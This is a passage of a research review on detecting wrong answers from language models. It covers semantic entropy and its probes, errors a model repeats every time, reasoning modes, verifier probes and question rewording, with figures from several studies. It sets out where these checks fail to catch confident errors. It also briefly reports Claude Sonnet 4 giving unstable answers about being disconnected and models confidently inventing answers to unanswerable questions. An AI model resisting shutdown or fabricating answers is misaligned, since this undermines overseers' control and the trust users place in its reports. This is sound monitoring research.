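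Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, replaced the sampling with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *hidden state*. This is the long list of numbers that the model computes internally at each token on the way to its next prediction. To train the probe, they:

1. asked the model a question and stored the hidden state at one layer and one token of its most likely answer;
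2. drew ten more answers at temperature 1 and computed their semantic entropy;
3. labelled the question "high" or "low", placing the boundary so that the scores on each side lay as close as possible to their own average;
4. fitted a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.

Training the probe requires the ten samples, but nobody has to know the right answers. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer to each new question. It can also flag a question from its last token, before the model has written anything, with slightly lower accuracy.

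Across models and question sets, the probes predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values, for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, probably reflect a shortcut. BioASQ contains many yes/no questions, which tend to have low entropy because they allow few distinct answers, so a probe can score well there by recognising the type of question. Another experiment suggests that probes do more than recognise question types. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B the passages that accompany the TriviaQA questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

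The obvious alternative to the entropy probe for detecting wrong answers is a probe that takes equally little compute but learns directly from answers marked right or wrong. The two performed about equally on the kinds of questions used in training. On new kinds of questions, the entropy probe's AUROC was higher, by margins that ranged from 2.2 points for Llama-2-70B with sentence-length answers to 10.5 points for Mistral-7B with short ones. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty may be easier to read from its internal state than the truth of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model.

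The probes take less computation than full semantic entropy but were less accurate at finding errors. They also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial service rarely have. Because a probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, it can't be expected to flag an error that the model repeats every time.

Another way to save money is to get more information from fewer samples. With two samples, the discrete version can return only 0 if they agree or ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if they don't. If a model answers 1912, 1921 and 1934 with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, its true entropy is 0.90, but two samples agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), and the estimate is then 0.

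*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) uses Bayesian statistics to avoid such overconfident estimates. The method starts with a range of possible distributions over the meanings, updates it with the samples, and reports the average entropy over the distributions that remain plausible. If it starts by treating every distribution over three meanings as equally likely, the average entropy is 0.83 before any sampling, 0.78 after two samples that agree, and 0.47 after ten that agree.

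These estimates fall slowly because they use only counts. The program also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer it wrote. If the exact text "It opened in 1912" had a probability of 0.85, the meaning "1912" must have a probability of at least 0.85, since other wordings can only add to it. With three possible meanings, a single sample is then enough to show that the entropy can't exceed 0.53. Ciosek and colleagues say that using these probabilities was key to their good results.

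Nobody knows in advance how many meanings a question allows, so the program estimates this from 200 training questions. It can also keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so most of the samples go to questions where the model's answers vary.

They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B, with four of the five collections from the *Nature* study. On average, it needed 59% as many samples as the discrete version to reach the same AUROC, or about six instead of ten. The advantage was largest with few samples. Averaged over the twelve combinations of model and collection, the method's AUROC was 0.75 with two samples per question, compared with 0.68 for the discrete version, and 0.78 compared with 0.76 with five samples.

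For Mistral, the newest and largest of the three models, the Bayesian estimate needed at least three samples to beat simpler scores that don't use semantic entropy. On the Google-search questions, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the Bayesian estimate with two samples. The method also depends on token probabilities, so an overseer who sees only text can't use it.

### How semantic entropy ranks on other tests

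Other researchers have obtained AUROCs for semantic entropy ranging from below 0.5 to above 0.9. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports some of the highest. They drew 20 samples per question from four models, Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.95. On CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about a text, its AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.85, the lowest AUROC of the four scores compared for every model except Mistral-7B. A score that measures similarity of meaning by degrees, instead of sorting answers into "same" and "different", did better than semantic entropy for all four models on both datasets.

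These numbers probably overstate performance, because Li and colleagues counted a question as correct only if at least 18 of the 20 samples resembled the reference answer. A question on which the model's answers varied between right and wrong therefore counted as an error, which favours any score that measures such variation.

When set to falsely flag 10% of correct answers, semantic entropy caught 76–87% of errors on TriviaQA and 51–57% on CoQA. At that false-alarm rate, if 5% of a system's answers were wrong and the check caught 55% of them, only about 22% of the answers it flagged would be wrong.

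*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found semantic entropy nearly useless. This benchmark compares six detection methods on four very small models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters), using five samples per question at temperature 0.7. Three of the methods appeared to give right answers slightly higher warning scores than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores before ranking them. The last column below undoes the reversal.

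| Method | AUROC as ranked | Without reversal |
|---|---|---|
| The model rates its own confidence | 0.688 | 0.688 |
| Overlap between the claims in the five samples | 0.638 | 0.638 |
| An entailment classifier compares claims with the source text | 0.584 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.527 | 0.473 |
| A judge model assesses the claims | 0.510 | 0.490 |
| Claims compared with retrieved documents | 0.454 | 0.546 |

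Semantic entropy came fourth when scores could be reversed, but last when they were used as the methods produced them. An overseer would need a set of marked answers to know that a score needs reversing.

To explain the reversal, Cherif suggests that small models converge on a common misconception when they are wrong and vary their wording more when they are right. The results for individual datasets don't fit this very well. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, semantic entropy before the reversal had an AUROC of about 0.55, slightly better than chance. Its AUROC was furthest below chance, at 0.30, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. But the models made only five errors in 200 answers there, so a few odd cases could account for that result.

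Pooling the collections also distorts the ranking. The models were wrong on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions and 2.5% of the ARC-Challenge questions, so a score that runs higher on multiple-choice questions will rank poorly even if it works within each collection. *HalluScan* used 50 questions per collection and a single run, so it is weak evidence about semantic entropy in general, but it gives an overseer of a small model good reason to test the method on answers already marked right or wrong before relying on it.

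### When correct answers get a high score

A model's answers can vary for reasons other than error. Suppose a town opened its library in 1912 and moved it to a new building in 1934. A well-informed model asked when the library opened might answer 1912 in half its samples and 1934 in the other half, for an entropy of 0.69 nats. Both dates are correct, because the question could refer to the original library or the new building.

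Some questions have several right answers even when their meaning is clear. If an overseer asks a model ten times to name a moon of Jupiter and gets Europa four times, Ganymede three times, Io twice and Callisto once, the entropy is 1.28. That is higher than the 0.90 for the library with three conflicting dates, even though every answer is correct.

A model that declines to answer can also get a high uncertainty score. GPT-4 often declined in the biography experiment, and Farquhar and colleagues assigned the maximum uncertainty whenever more than half the answers to a question contained a phrase such as "not available" or "unknown". This rule is sensible for deciding which claims to distrust, but it means that a high score in that experiment may reflect declined answers rather than conflicting ones.

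Statisticians distinguish *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which is present in the subject matter. Semantic entropy combines the two. Farquhar and colleagues say that separating them would make the approach more useful, and Ciosek and colleagues expect that an accurate measure of the epistemic part would almost certainly improve detection. Until such a measure exists, the overseer can look at the groups of answers as well as the score. Io and Europa are plainly compatible answers to a request for one moon. Two dates for a library are harder to interpret, because only someone who knows about the second building can tell that both may be right.

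## Experiments on errors that a model repeats every time

Semantic entropy can also fail by giving a wrong answer a low score, as it does when every sample dates the library's opening to 1921. Tan and colleagues measured how common such repeated errors are and how well several warning signals detect them.

The requirement that all 15 extra samples match the wrong main answer is strict. A model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time meets it in only 46% of trials (0.95¹⁵), but an overseer who draws five samples from that model sees no disagreement 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The published counts therefore leave out many errors that a check with few samples would miss.

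### Frequency in larger models

Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion on science questions (SciQ) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). Larger models made far fewer arbitrary errors than smaller ones, but roughly as many repeated errors or slightly more.

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, a small model makes 300 arbitrary errors and 100 repeated ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. Repeated errors are then a quarter of the small model's errors and half of the larger model's. If right answers score the same in both models, the AUROC for all errors is the average of the AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by their shares. For semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B and SciQ, Tan and colleagues measured 0.88 on arbitrary errors and 0.46 on repeated ones. With those figures, resampling would be worse at finding the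 larger model's errors, with an overall AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78 for the small model, even though the larger model makes half as many errors.

### How much each signal loses

To compare the two kinds of error fairly, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for each model. In one set every wrong answer was a repeated error, and in the other every wrong answer was arbitrary. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. The AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ were:

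| Warning signal | Arbitrary errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (ten samples) | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

P(True) is simpler here than in the *Nature* study. The model is given only the question and its own answer, without other samples or worked examples, and the score is the probability it assigns to "True". The probe is a small neural network that takes the model's hidden state at the last token as input.

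Semantic entropy did about as badly in the other tests. Across four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model) and both question sets, its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on arbitrary errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on repeated ones.

The AUROC can fall below 0.5 here because some right answers vary. If every repeated error scores exactly zero, it ties with any right answer that never varies, which counts as half, and scores below any right answer that does. The AUROC is then (1 − v)/2, where v is the share of right answers with some variation. Under this simplified assumption, an AUROC of 0.46 means that about 8% of the right answers varied. Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so some repeated errors must have scored above zero.

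Semantic entropy's sharp drop in performance on repeated errors follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues defined those errors, because they selected errors that didn't vary and semantic entropy measures variation. All the other signals also did worse on repeated errors, for every model and both sets of questions. Those results are more informative, since Tan and colleagues used neither token probabilities nor hidden states to select the errors.

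### Separating the finding from the definition

Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) address this circularity in *The Detectability Gap*. They drew three answers to each question from each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 write from left to right, while LLaDA and Dream are *diffusion* language models, which start from masked text and fill in its tokens over many steps. A question counted as an error if none of the model's three answers contained the correct answer, and as a repeated error if at least two of the three wrong answers matched.

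This standard is much looser than the one Tan and colleagues use. A model that gives one wrong answer 70% of the time and scatters its other wrong answers would meet the looser standard in 78% of trials, but would almost never give the same answer 15 times in a row. Under that standard, LLaDA, Qwen and Llama repeated 59% to 77% of their errors, compared with 16% to 30% for Dream.

Disagreement between the three answers had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96 on varying errors and 0.34 to 0.55 on repeated ones. Darshan and colleagues don't treat this gap as independent evidence, because disagreement was almost perfectly correlated with the quantity they had used to sort the errors. So they kept the sorting fixed and tried other scores. The gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 with a score based on the words the full replies share, and to between 0.08 and 0.26 with one based on similarity of meaning. It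 stayed positive in all twelve combinations of model and question set. These scores still compare the same three replies, so they are only partly independent of the sorting.

In a cleaner test on the two diffusion models, Darshan and colleagues trained a classifier on when a single answer's tokens became fixed, how confident the model was just before that, and how much its confidence then changed. The classifier did not use the other two answers. For LLaDA, its AUROC was still 0.09 to 0.12 lower on repeated errors than on varying ones across all three question sets. For Dream, AUROC was also lower on all three, but only one gap was statistically significant. Even within a single run, repeated errors seem to resemble right answers more closely than varying errors do, but the difference is much smaller than the raw gap of 0.35 to 0.46 suggests.

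### Repeated answers with high and low confidence

Token probabilities could catch a repeated error if the model gives its answer with little confidence each time. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by both properties and predicts which checks can find each kind:

| | Answer varies | Answer repeats |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | "Drift": resampling or a judge model | "Entrenched": only a judge model with independent training |
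| **Low token probability** | "Confabulation": resampling, token probabilities or a judge model | "Knotted": token probabilities or a judge model |

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash, with five samples per question at temperature 1. On TriviaQA, the best score of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama-3-8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.63 to 0.67 for Gemini. Chauhan attributes the drop to a larger share of confident, repeated errors in the stronger models. This fits the trend Tan and colleagues found, although the three models differ in much more than size.

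Chauhan also tests the scheme on questions about famous and obscure subjects, and predicts that answers about famous ones will be steady and confident. For Llama-3-8B, this was true in 87% of cases. But the groups in this test add up to nearly all the questions, so they include right answers as well as errors. Correct answers about a famous person's occupation will also be steady and confident, so the result provides little evidence about errors.

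The most striking failure came on 500 questions that have no answer, which a model should decline. The three models made up answers to 88% to 93% of them. No score had an AUROC above 0.59 for any model, and for GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC of GPT-4o's P(True) fell from 0.68 on TriviaQA to 0.33, so it usually rated an invented answer as more likely to be true than a proper refusal. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a different developer, as the judge gave an AUROC of only 0.53 for GPT-4o and Gemini.

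According to Chauhan, the models confidently invent the same answer every time, so the scores have no variation to measure. The evidence doesn't establish this for GPT-4o and Gemini. The analysis sorted their answers by consistency using a score that counts word-for-word matches, and that score was zero for every question, so it can't show which answers the models repeated. The sorting did work for Llama-3-8B, where it classified 62% of the answers as confident and repeated, and 27% as confident but varying. Chauhan recommends using a separate filter to identify unanswerable questions before applying any of these scores.

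### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in their training too. Althoubi (2026) avoids this problem in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by using Qwen3, a family of models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

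The study tests eight models on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. It draws eight answers per problem from each model at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. Half of the samples come from the most important comparison, between the two modes of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The rest come from the Olmo-3-Think reasoning models and the Gemma-3 models, which don't reason.

Althoubi measures repetition with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are the same. If a problem has n wrong answers and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the index is

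C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, eight sampled answers about the library's opening year might include three right answers and five wrong ones: 1921 three times, 1934 once and 1908 once. Only the wrong answers count towards C. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered ways to draw two of them, and 3 × 2 = 6 of these give 1921 twice, so C = 6/20 = 0.3. C would be 1 if all five wrong answers were identical and 0 if they were all different. Althoubi averages the index over all problems with at least two wrong answers.

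The table below compares results with reasoning off and on. "Mostly wrong" is the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right.

| Benchmark | Collision, 8B | Collision, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11% → 3% | 12% → 3% |
| AIME (harder competition maths) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 80% → 17% | 79% → 14% |
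| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 31% → 6% | 31% → 5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47% → 34% | 39% → 27% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, 10 options) | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21% → 15% | 19% → 11% |

The collision index rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. They aren't fully independent, because they come from only two sets of weights, so Althoubi prefers to say, more cautiously, that two models each showed a rise on all five benchmarks. Six of the ten rises are individually statistically distinguishable from zero.

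The two modes may differ on the index because they get different problems wrong. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B made at least two errors on 117 problems without reasoning but on only 25 with it, and those 25 may be problems with one tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12. The samples are small, with 21 problems for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and the printed confidence intervals exclude zero in only three of the nine, although Althoubi writes that four do.

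Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size or training data can't explain the result. But the model may have learned different habits for each mode during training, so the effect of switching modes may not come from the reasoning text alone. In the wider comparison on MATH-500, all four reasoning models had a collision index above 0.45, the threshold Althoubi had fixed in advance, and all four other models were below it. The groups overlapped on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

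### Fewer errors but a larger share repeated

Reasoning made errors more alike but much less common. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of mostly wrong problems fell from 37% to 14%. Multiplying the number of problems with at least two errors by the average collision index gives a rough measure of total repeated error. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered this product from about 88 (135 × 0.65) to 77 (100 × 0.77) on GPQA-Diamond, and from about 44 to 13 on MATH-500. So reasoning reduced repeated error too, though by less than it reduced error overall.

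These opposing effects led Althoubi to withdraw a claim from an earlier version of the paper. On MATH-500, a majority vote over eight samples achieved 25% of the possible improvement in accuracy, both for models with reasoning and for those without. The average gain was smaller with reasoning, at 1.1 percentage points compared with 3.5, but the reasoning models had far fewer errors left to correct, so the difference does not show that reasoning makes voting less useful. Althoubi also dropped a second measure, the share of problems on which every sample was wrong, because it too depends on how accurate the model is.

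A fairer test of voting uses only problems where some samples are right but most are wrong. Reasoning models reached the right answer by vote on 9.8% of these, compared with 14.4% for the other models. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10), and Althoubi doesn't claim that it confirms the theory. Of 16 predictions Althoubi wrote down before the relevant analyses, 11 held, one held in part and four failed.

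AUROC, which measures how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones, is the more direct result for an overseer who uses agreement as a warning signal. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.95 on MATH-500 without reasoning and 0.92 with it. On the other four benchmarks combined, it was 0.87 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. Qwen3-32B showed a similar pattern. The drop with reasoning was modest and did not appear on every benchmark, and agreement still worked well in both modes. These tests counted all errors, including the many that the model did not repeat every time.

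### Longer reasoning and erratic failures

Althoubi's result seems to contradict Hägele and colleagues, who found that a larger share of a model's error came from variance when it reasoned for longer. Their measure is different, however. For a multiple-choice question, it represents each run as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, and averages the lists over all runs. *Squared bias* is the squared distance between this average and the right answer. *Variance* is the average squared distance between a single run and the average. If a model is right with probability p and gives wrong answer j with probability wⱼ, then

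bias² = (1 − p)² + Σ wⱼ²

variance = 1 − p² − Σ wⱼ²

Bias² and variance add up to 2(1 − p), the total error. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total *error-incoherence*. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0. A model that gives the right answer in half its runs and the same wrong answer in the other half has an incoherence of 0.5, since bias² and variance are both 0.5.

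Some algebra connects this measure to the collision index. If C is the chance that two wrong answers match, then Σ wⱼ² = (1 − p)²C, and

error-incoherence = [1 + p − (1 − p)C] / 2

Incoherence falls when a model's wrong answers repeat more often, but it rises with accuracy. If reasoning lifts a model's accuracy on a question from 20% to 60% and the collision index from 0.3 to 0.8, incoherence rises from 0.48 to 0.64. It rises even though the wrong answers are more alike, because the model now switches between the right answer and one common wrong answer.

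When a model can only pass or fail, all failures count as the same, so C = 1 and incoherence equals p. This applies to each software test in the coding experiments of Hägele and colleagues. Errors on a test are "incoherent" to the extent that the model sometimes passes it, so high incoherence suggests that running the model again may fix the problem.

These formulas describe the version of the measure based on the *Brier score*, a squared-error score for probabilities. For their main results, Hägele and colleagues used a version based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and asked the commercial models for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. They found the same pattern with both versions. On GPQA and MMLU they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, using ten sets with three samples each, so their variance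 includes sensitivity to both the prompt and the random seed.

The two studies also compare different things. Much of the evidence from Hägele and colleagues comes from sorting questions by how long a model reasons about them. Questions that a model reasons about for longer are also harder, so this comparison doesn't show what happens when a model reasons more about the same question. In their experiment closest to Althoubi's, they allowed the models to reason more, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This result is more consistent with Althoubi's than in conflict with it.

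Another of their comparisons, which is harder to reconcile, divided the runs on each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but incoherence was much higher in the longer half. Either the wrong answers were more scattered in longer runs, or the model got fewer questions always right or always wrong. The first explanation would mean that switching reasoning on makes errors more alike, while unusually long reasoning scatters them again. Althoubi cites an experiment consistent with the first explanation, in which forcing a reasoning model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate. Computing the collision index separately for long and short runs would show which explanation is right.

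Hägele and colleagues also tested how much resampling reduces each part of the error. They drew 320 answers per question from o4-mini on GPQA and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias didn't change.

The studies' findings on model size conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they concern different kinds of questions. Tan and colleagues used questions about single facts, while Hägele and colleagues found that larger models' errors were no more consistent on the hardest questions, which take long reasoning. An overseer should probably expect repeated errors to matter most for factual recall and erratic ones to matter more in long, difficult tasks.

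Few of these measurements concern behaviour more seriously aberrant than a wrong answer. One exception comes from Hägele and colleagues, who put a set of safety questions to Claude Sonnet 4. When asked about being disconnected, the model switched between the two available answers on nearly every new sample. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it shows that resampling can expose unstable attitudes to safety, but not how often it would do so.

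### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that arise in later, supervised training. They did not test either idea.

Some apparent repeated errors could also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the key is wrong, a well-informed model will give the true answer every time, and the experimenters will record a repeated error. Such cases wouldn't become rarer in larger models, so they could help explain the flat trend. But they can't be the main explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a repeated error. If the key were usually at fault, the larger model would have given the same supposedly wrong answer much more often.

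The 9.6% figure is also evidence against the idea that all models absorb the same misconceptions. It is a low estimate of the overlap, though, because a question counted only if Llama repeated the error in all 15 samples. If Llama gave Qwen's wrong answer in 14 of them, the question would not count, even though an overseer who asked Llama once would almost certainly see the two models agree. The figure also comes from a single pair of models, the second of which is five times the size of the first.

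Darshan and colleagues found further evidence that whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. LLaDA and Dream both failed on 347 questions. On 181 of them, LLaDA repeated its error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Both models repeated an error on 67.

A model may also fall back on a typical answer when it doesn't know the specific one. Chauhan observed that a model asked for an obscure person's occupation would sometimes settle on "politician" and repeat it confidently. In multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain answer positions can also make a model repeat an error. Althoubi cites an experiment by Ding in which shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%, so some of the earlier agreement was probably based on an option's letter rather than its content.

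Althoubi proposes that in reasoning models, the chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down. Training may contribute to this. Saha and colleagues, whom Althoubi cites, found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduces the variety of ways a model continues its reasoning. They studied only reasoning that led to right answers, so applying their finding to errors is an extrapolation.

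### Warning signs within a single model

Some signals from the same model remain partly useful for detecting repeated errors. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.75 on these errors, depending on the model and the questions. A probe of the model's hidden state did better, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection, and between 0.69 and 0.79 when they came from different collections. Unlike a probe that predicts semantic entropy, this kind has to be trained on answers that someone has marked right or wrong.

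Token probabilities are less dependable. Darshan and colleagues report that LLaDA's average confidence on TriviaQA was 0.951 for right answers and 0.950 for wrong ones. Althoubi combined six signals in a formula to predict whether Qwen3-8B was right. A high probability for the final answer made the formula more likely to predict a right answer when reasoning was off, but less likely when it was on. This reversal did not occur in Qwen3-32B. Althoubi also tried to improve majority voting by giving more weight to confident answers. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark showed a statistically significant gain, mainly because the weights changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases.

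The position of a probe within the model can matter too. Chauhan trained probes on TriviaQA answers from Llama-3-8B, then tested whether they could tell invented answers from appropriate ones on the unanswerable questions. A probe at the final layer was no better than chance, at 0.43. A probe at layer 8, about a quarter of the way through the model, reached 0.63, and one at layer 24 reached 0.61, but one at layer 16 was again at chance. Only the layer 8 result remained significant after correcting for the four layers tested. The model may hold some information about whether a question is answerable that doesn't reach its output, but the evidence is weak.

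The classifier that Darshan and colleagues trained on the course of a single run had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.79 on repeated errors by LLaDA and Dream, well above what disagreement between samples achieved. The method relies on the step-by-step process by which diffusion models fill in a text, so it doesn't apply directly to models that write from left to right.

### Adding a second model's hidden state

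Because repeated errors seldom recurred in another model, Tan and colleagues added a probe of a verifier model. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer but doesn't write an answer of its own. A second probe then estimates from the verifier's hidden state whether the answer is wrong, and the final warning score is

(1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

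They choose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on a separate set of marked answers. The verifier processes each answer only once, so the method takes much less computation than drawing ten or more extra samples.

Adding the probe raised the AUROC on repeated errors in every test. The average gain was about 6 points when the training and test questions came from the same collection and about 8 points when they came from different collections. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 in the first case and from 0.73 to 0.83 in the second. Repeated errors were still harder to detect than arbitrary ones in all the tests.

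Tan and colleagues also tried four different verifiers on the repeated errors that Qwen2.5-7B made on SciQ:

| Verifier | Weight on the verifier (λ) | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.825 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |

A verifier from a different family did slightly better than one of similar size from the same family, but size made more difference. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weight was 1, so the first model's hidden state added nothing useful. Much of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge rather than its independence. Someone overseeing the most capable model available has no larger verifier to use. The two small verifiers are a better guide to that situation, and they improved the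 AUROC by only one or two points.

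## Experiments that reword or alter the question

A wrong answer that a model gives every time may still depend on how the overseer phrased the question. In an example from *SAC3*, a model was asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" and said no, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it, but 3691 is prime. The model still said no when the question was repeated, although it once gave the divisors as 7 and 19. It said yes when asked "Is the number 3691 prime?" and when given two other rewordings.

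### Comparing answers across wordings

To turn this into a warning score, *SAC3* has a language model write ten rewordings of the question, then checks whether each means the same as the original and discards any that don't. The model under test answers the remaining versions, and the score is the fraction of those answers that conflict with the original one. If eight of ten conflict, the score is 0.8. The comparison has to include the questions as well as the answers, because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "no" to "Is 3691 divisible by any number besides 1 and itself?" In the full method, a verifier model also answers the original question and the rewordings, and its conflicts with the original answer raise the score.

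The main tests used GPT-3.5 on two sets of 500 yes/no questions, about prime numbers and about where US senators went to college, and two smaller sets of open questions whose answers people had marked by hand. The AUROCs were:

| Check | Primes | Senators | HotpotQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question ten times | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Reword the question | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
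| Ask a verifier (Guanaco-33B) | – | – | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Reword and ask the verifier | – | – | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The near-perfect scores on the yes/no questions are less impressive than they look. Every number in the first set is prime, and the experimenters, not the model, wrote the wrong answer for each number: "No, it is not a prime number." A program that answered yes to every rewording would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly without doing any arithmetic. Some rewordings also make the question easier, such as "Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691?", which replaces the word "prime" with its definition.

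The senator questions have the same weakness, since the right answer is always no. Rewording also worked less well on them with other models. In a test that contained only false answers, it caught 97% of the false senator claims with GPT-3.5, but 62% with GPT-4 and 66% with PaLM 2. The verifier caught even fewer (46% with Guanaco-33B) because it often declined to answer.

On the open-ended questions, which are a better guide, rewording scored about 7 points higher than repetition for GPT-3.5, and 5 to 8 points higher for GPT-4 and PaLM 2. The verifier's answers helped on HotpotQA, where it did better than GPT-3.5, but not on NQ-Open, where it didn't. Most of the benefit of rewording came from the first five versions, and *SAC3* suggests that two to four are enough in practice.

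### Answers that change while accuracy does not

Rewording can also change an answer that was right. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured how often this happens in 16 open models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions from eight collections in several equivalent ways. For most collections they changed only the order of the options or of the worked examples in the prompt, and for one they had a small model paraphrase the text.

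On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat was right about 35% of the time however the prompt was arranged, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. But on 61% of the questions, at least one arrangement changed its answer. Accuracy stayed flat because rearranging the prompt corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on only 31% of the questions. The 61% and 31% figures depend on how many arrangements were tried, since one changed answer is enough for a question to count.

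A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. On a Med-HALT question about a pregnant woman with symptoms of Lyme disease, Llama-3-8B's answer changed when the options were reordered. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, every time. A consistency check would flag only Llama-3-8B's error.

Ganesh and colleagues then examined what four common warning scores, one adapted from SelfCheckGPT, measure. For each model, they averaged each score over right answers and over wrong ones, then tested whether the two averages differed systematically across the 16 models. They did the same for steady and changeable answers, counting an answer as steady if two randomly chosen arrangements produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. Across the twelve combinations of three collections and four scores, steady and changeable answers differed significantly (p < 0.05)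 in eleven, and right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where models tend to repeat popular misconceptions, none of the four scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Ganesh and colleagues conclude from this that detectors detect consistency, not correctness. It would be fairer to say that they detect consistency more than correctness, since half of the tests for correctness were significant. A p-value also indicates how confident we can be that a difference exists, not how large it is, and averaging over each model's answers hides how well a score ranks individual answers. Ganesh and colleagues acknowledge the problem with averaging, and that they tried only simple detectors. Still, the TruthfulQA result is what we would expect if these scores measure how settled an answer is, and it agrees with the low AUROCs that Tan and colleagues found for repeated errors.

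Many deployed systems look up documents before they answer, which complicates a paraphrase check. When Ganesh and colleagues added a Wikipedia search, more answers became consistently correct across wordings. Some errors that had been consistent began to vary with the wording, because different wordings retrieved different documents. Those errors are then easier to catch, but a conflict between two wordings may come from the search rather than from the model.

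### Errors that some rewording corrects

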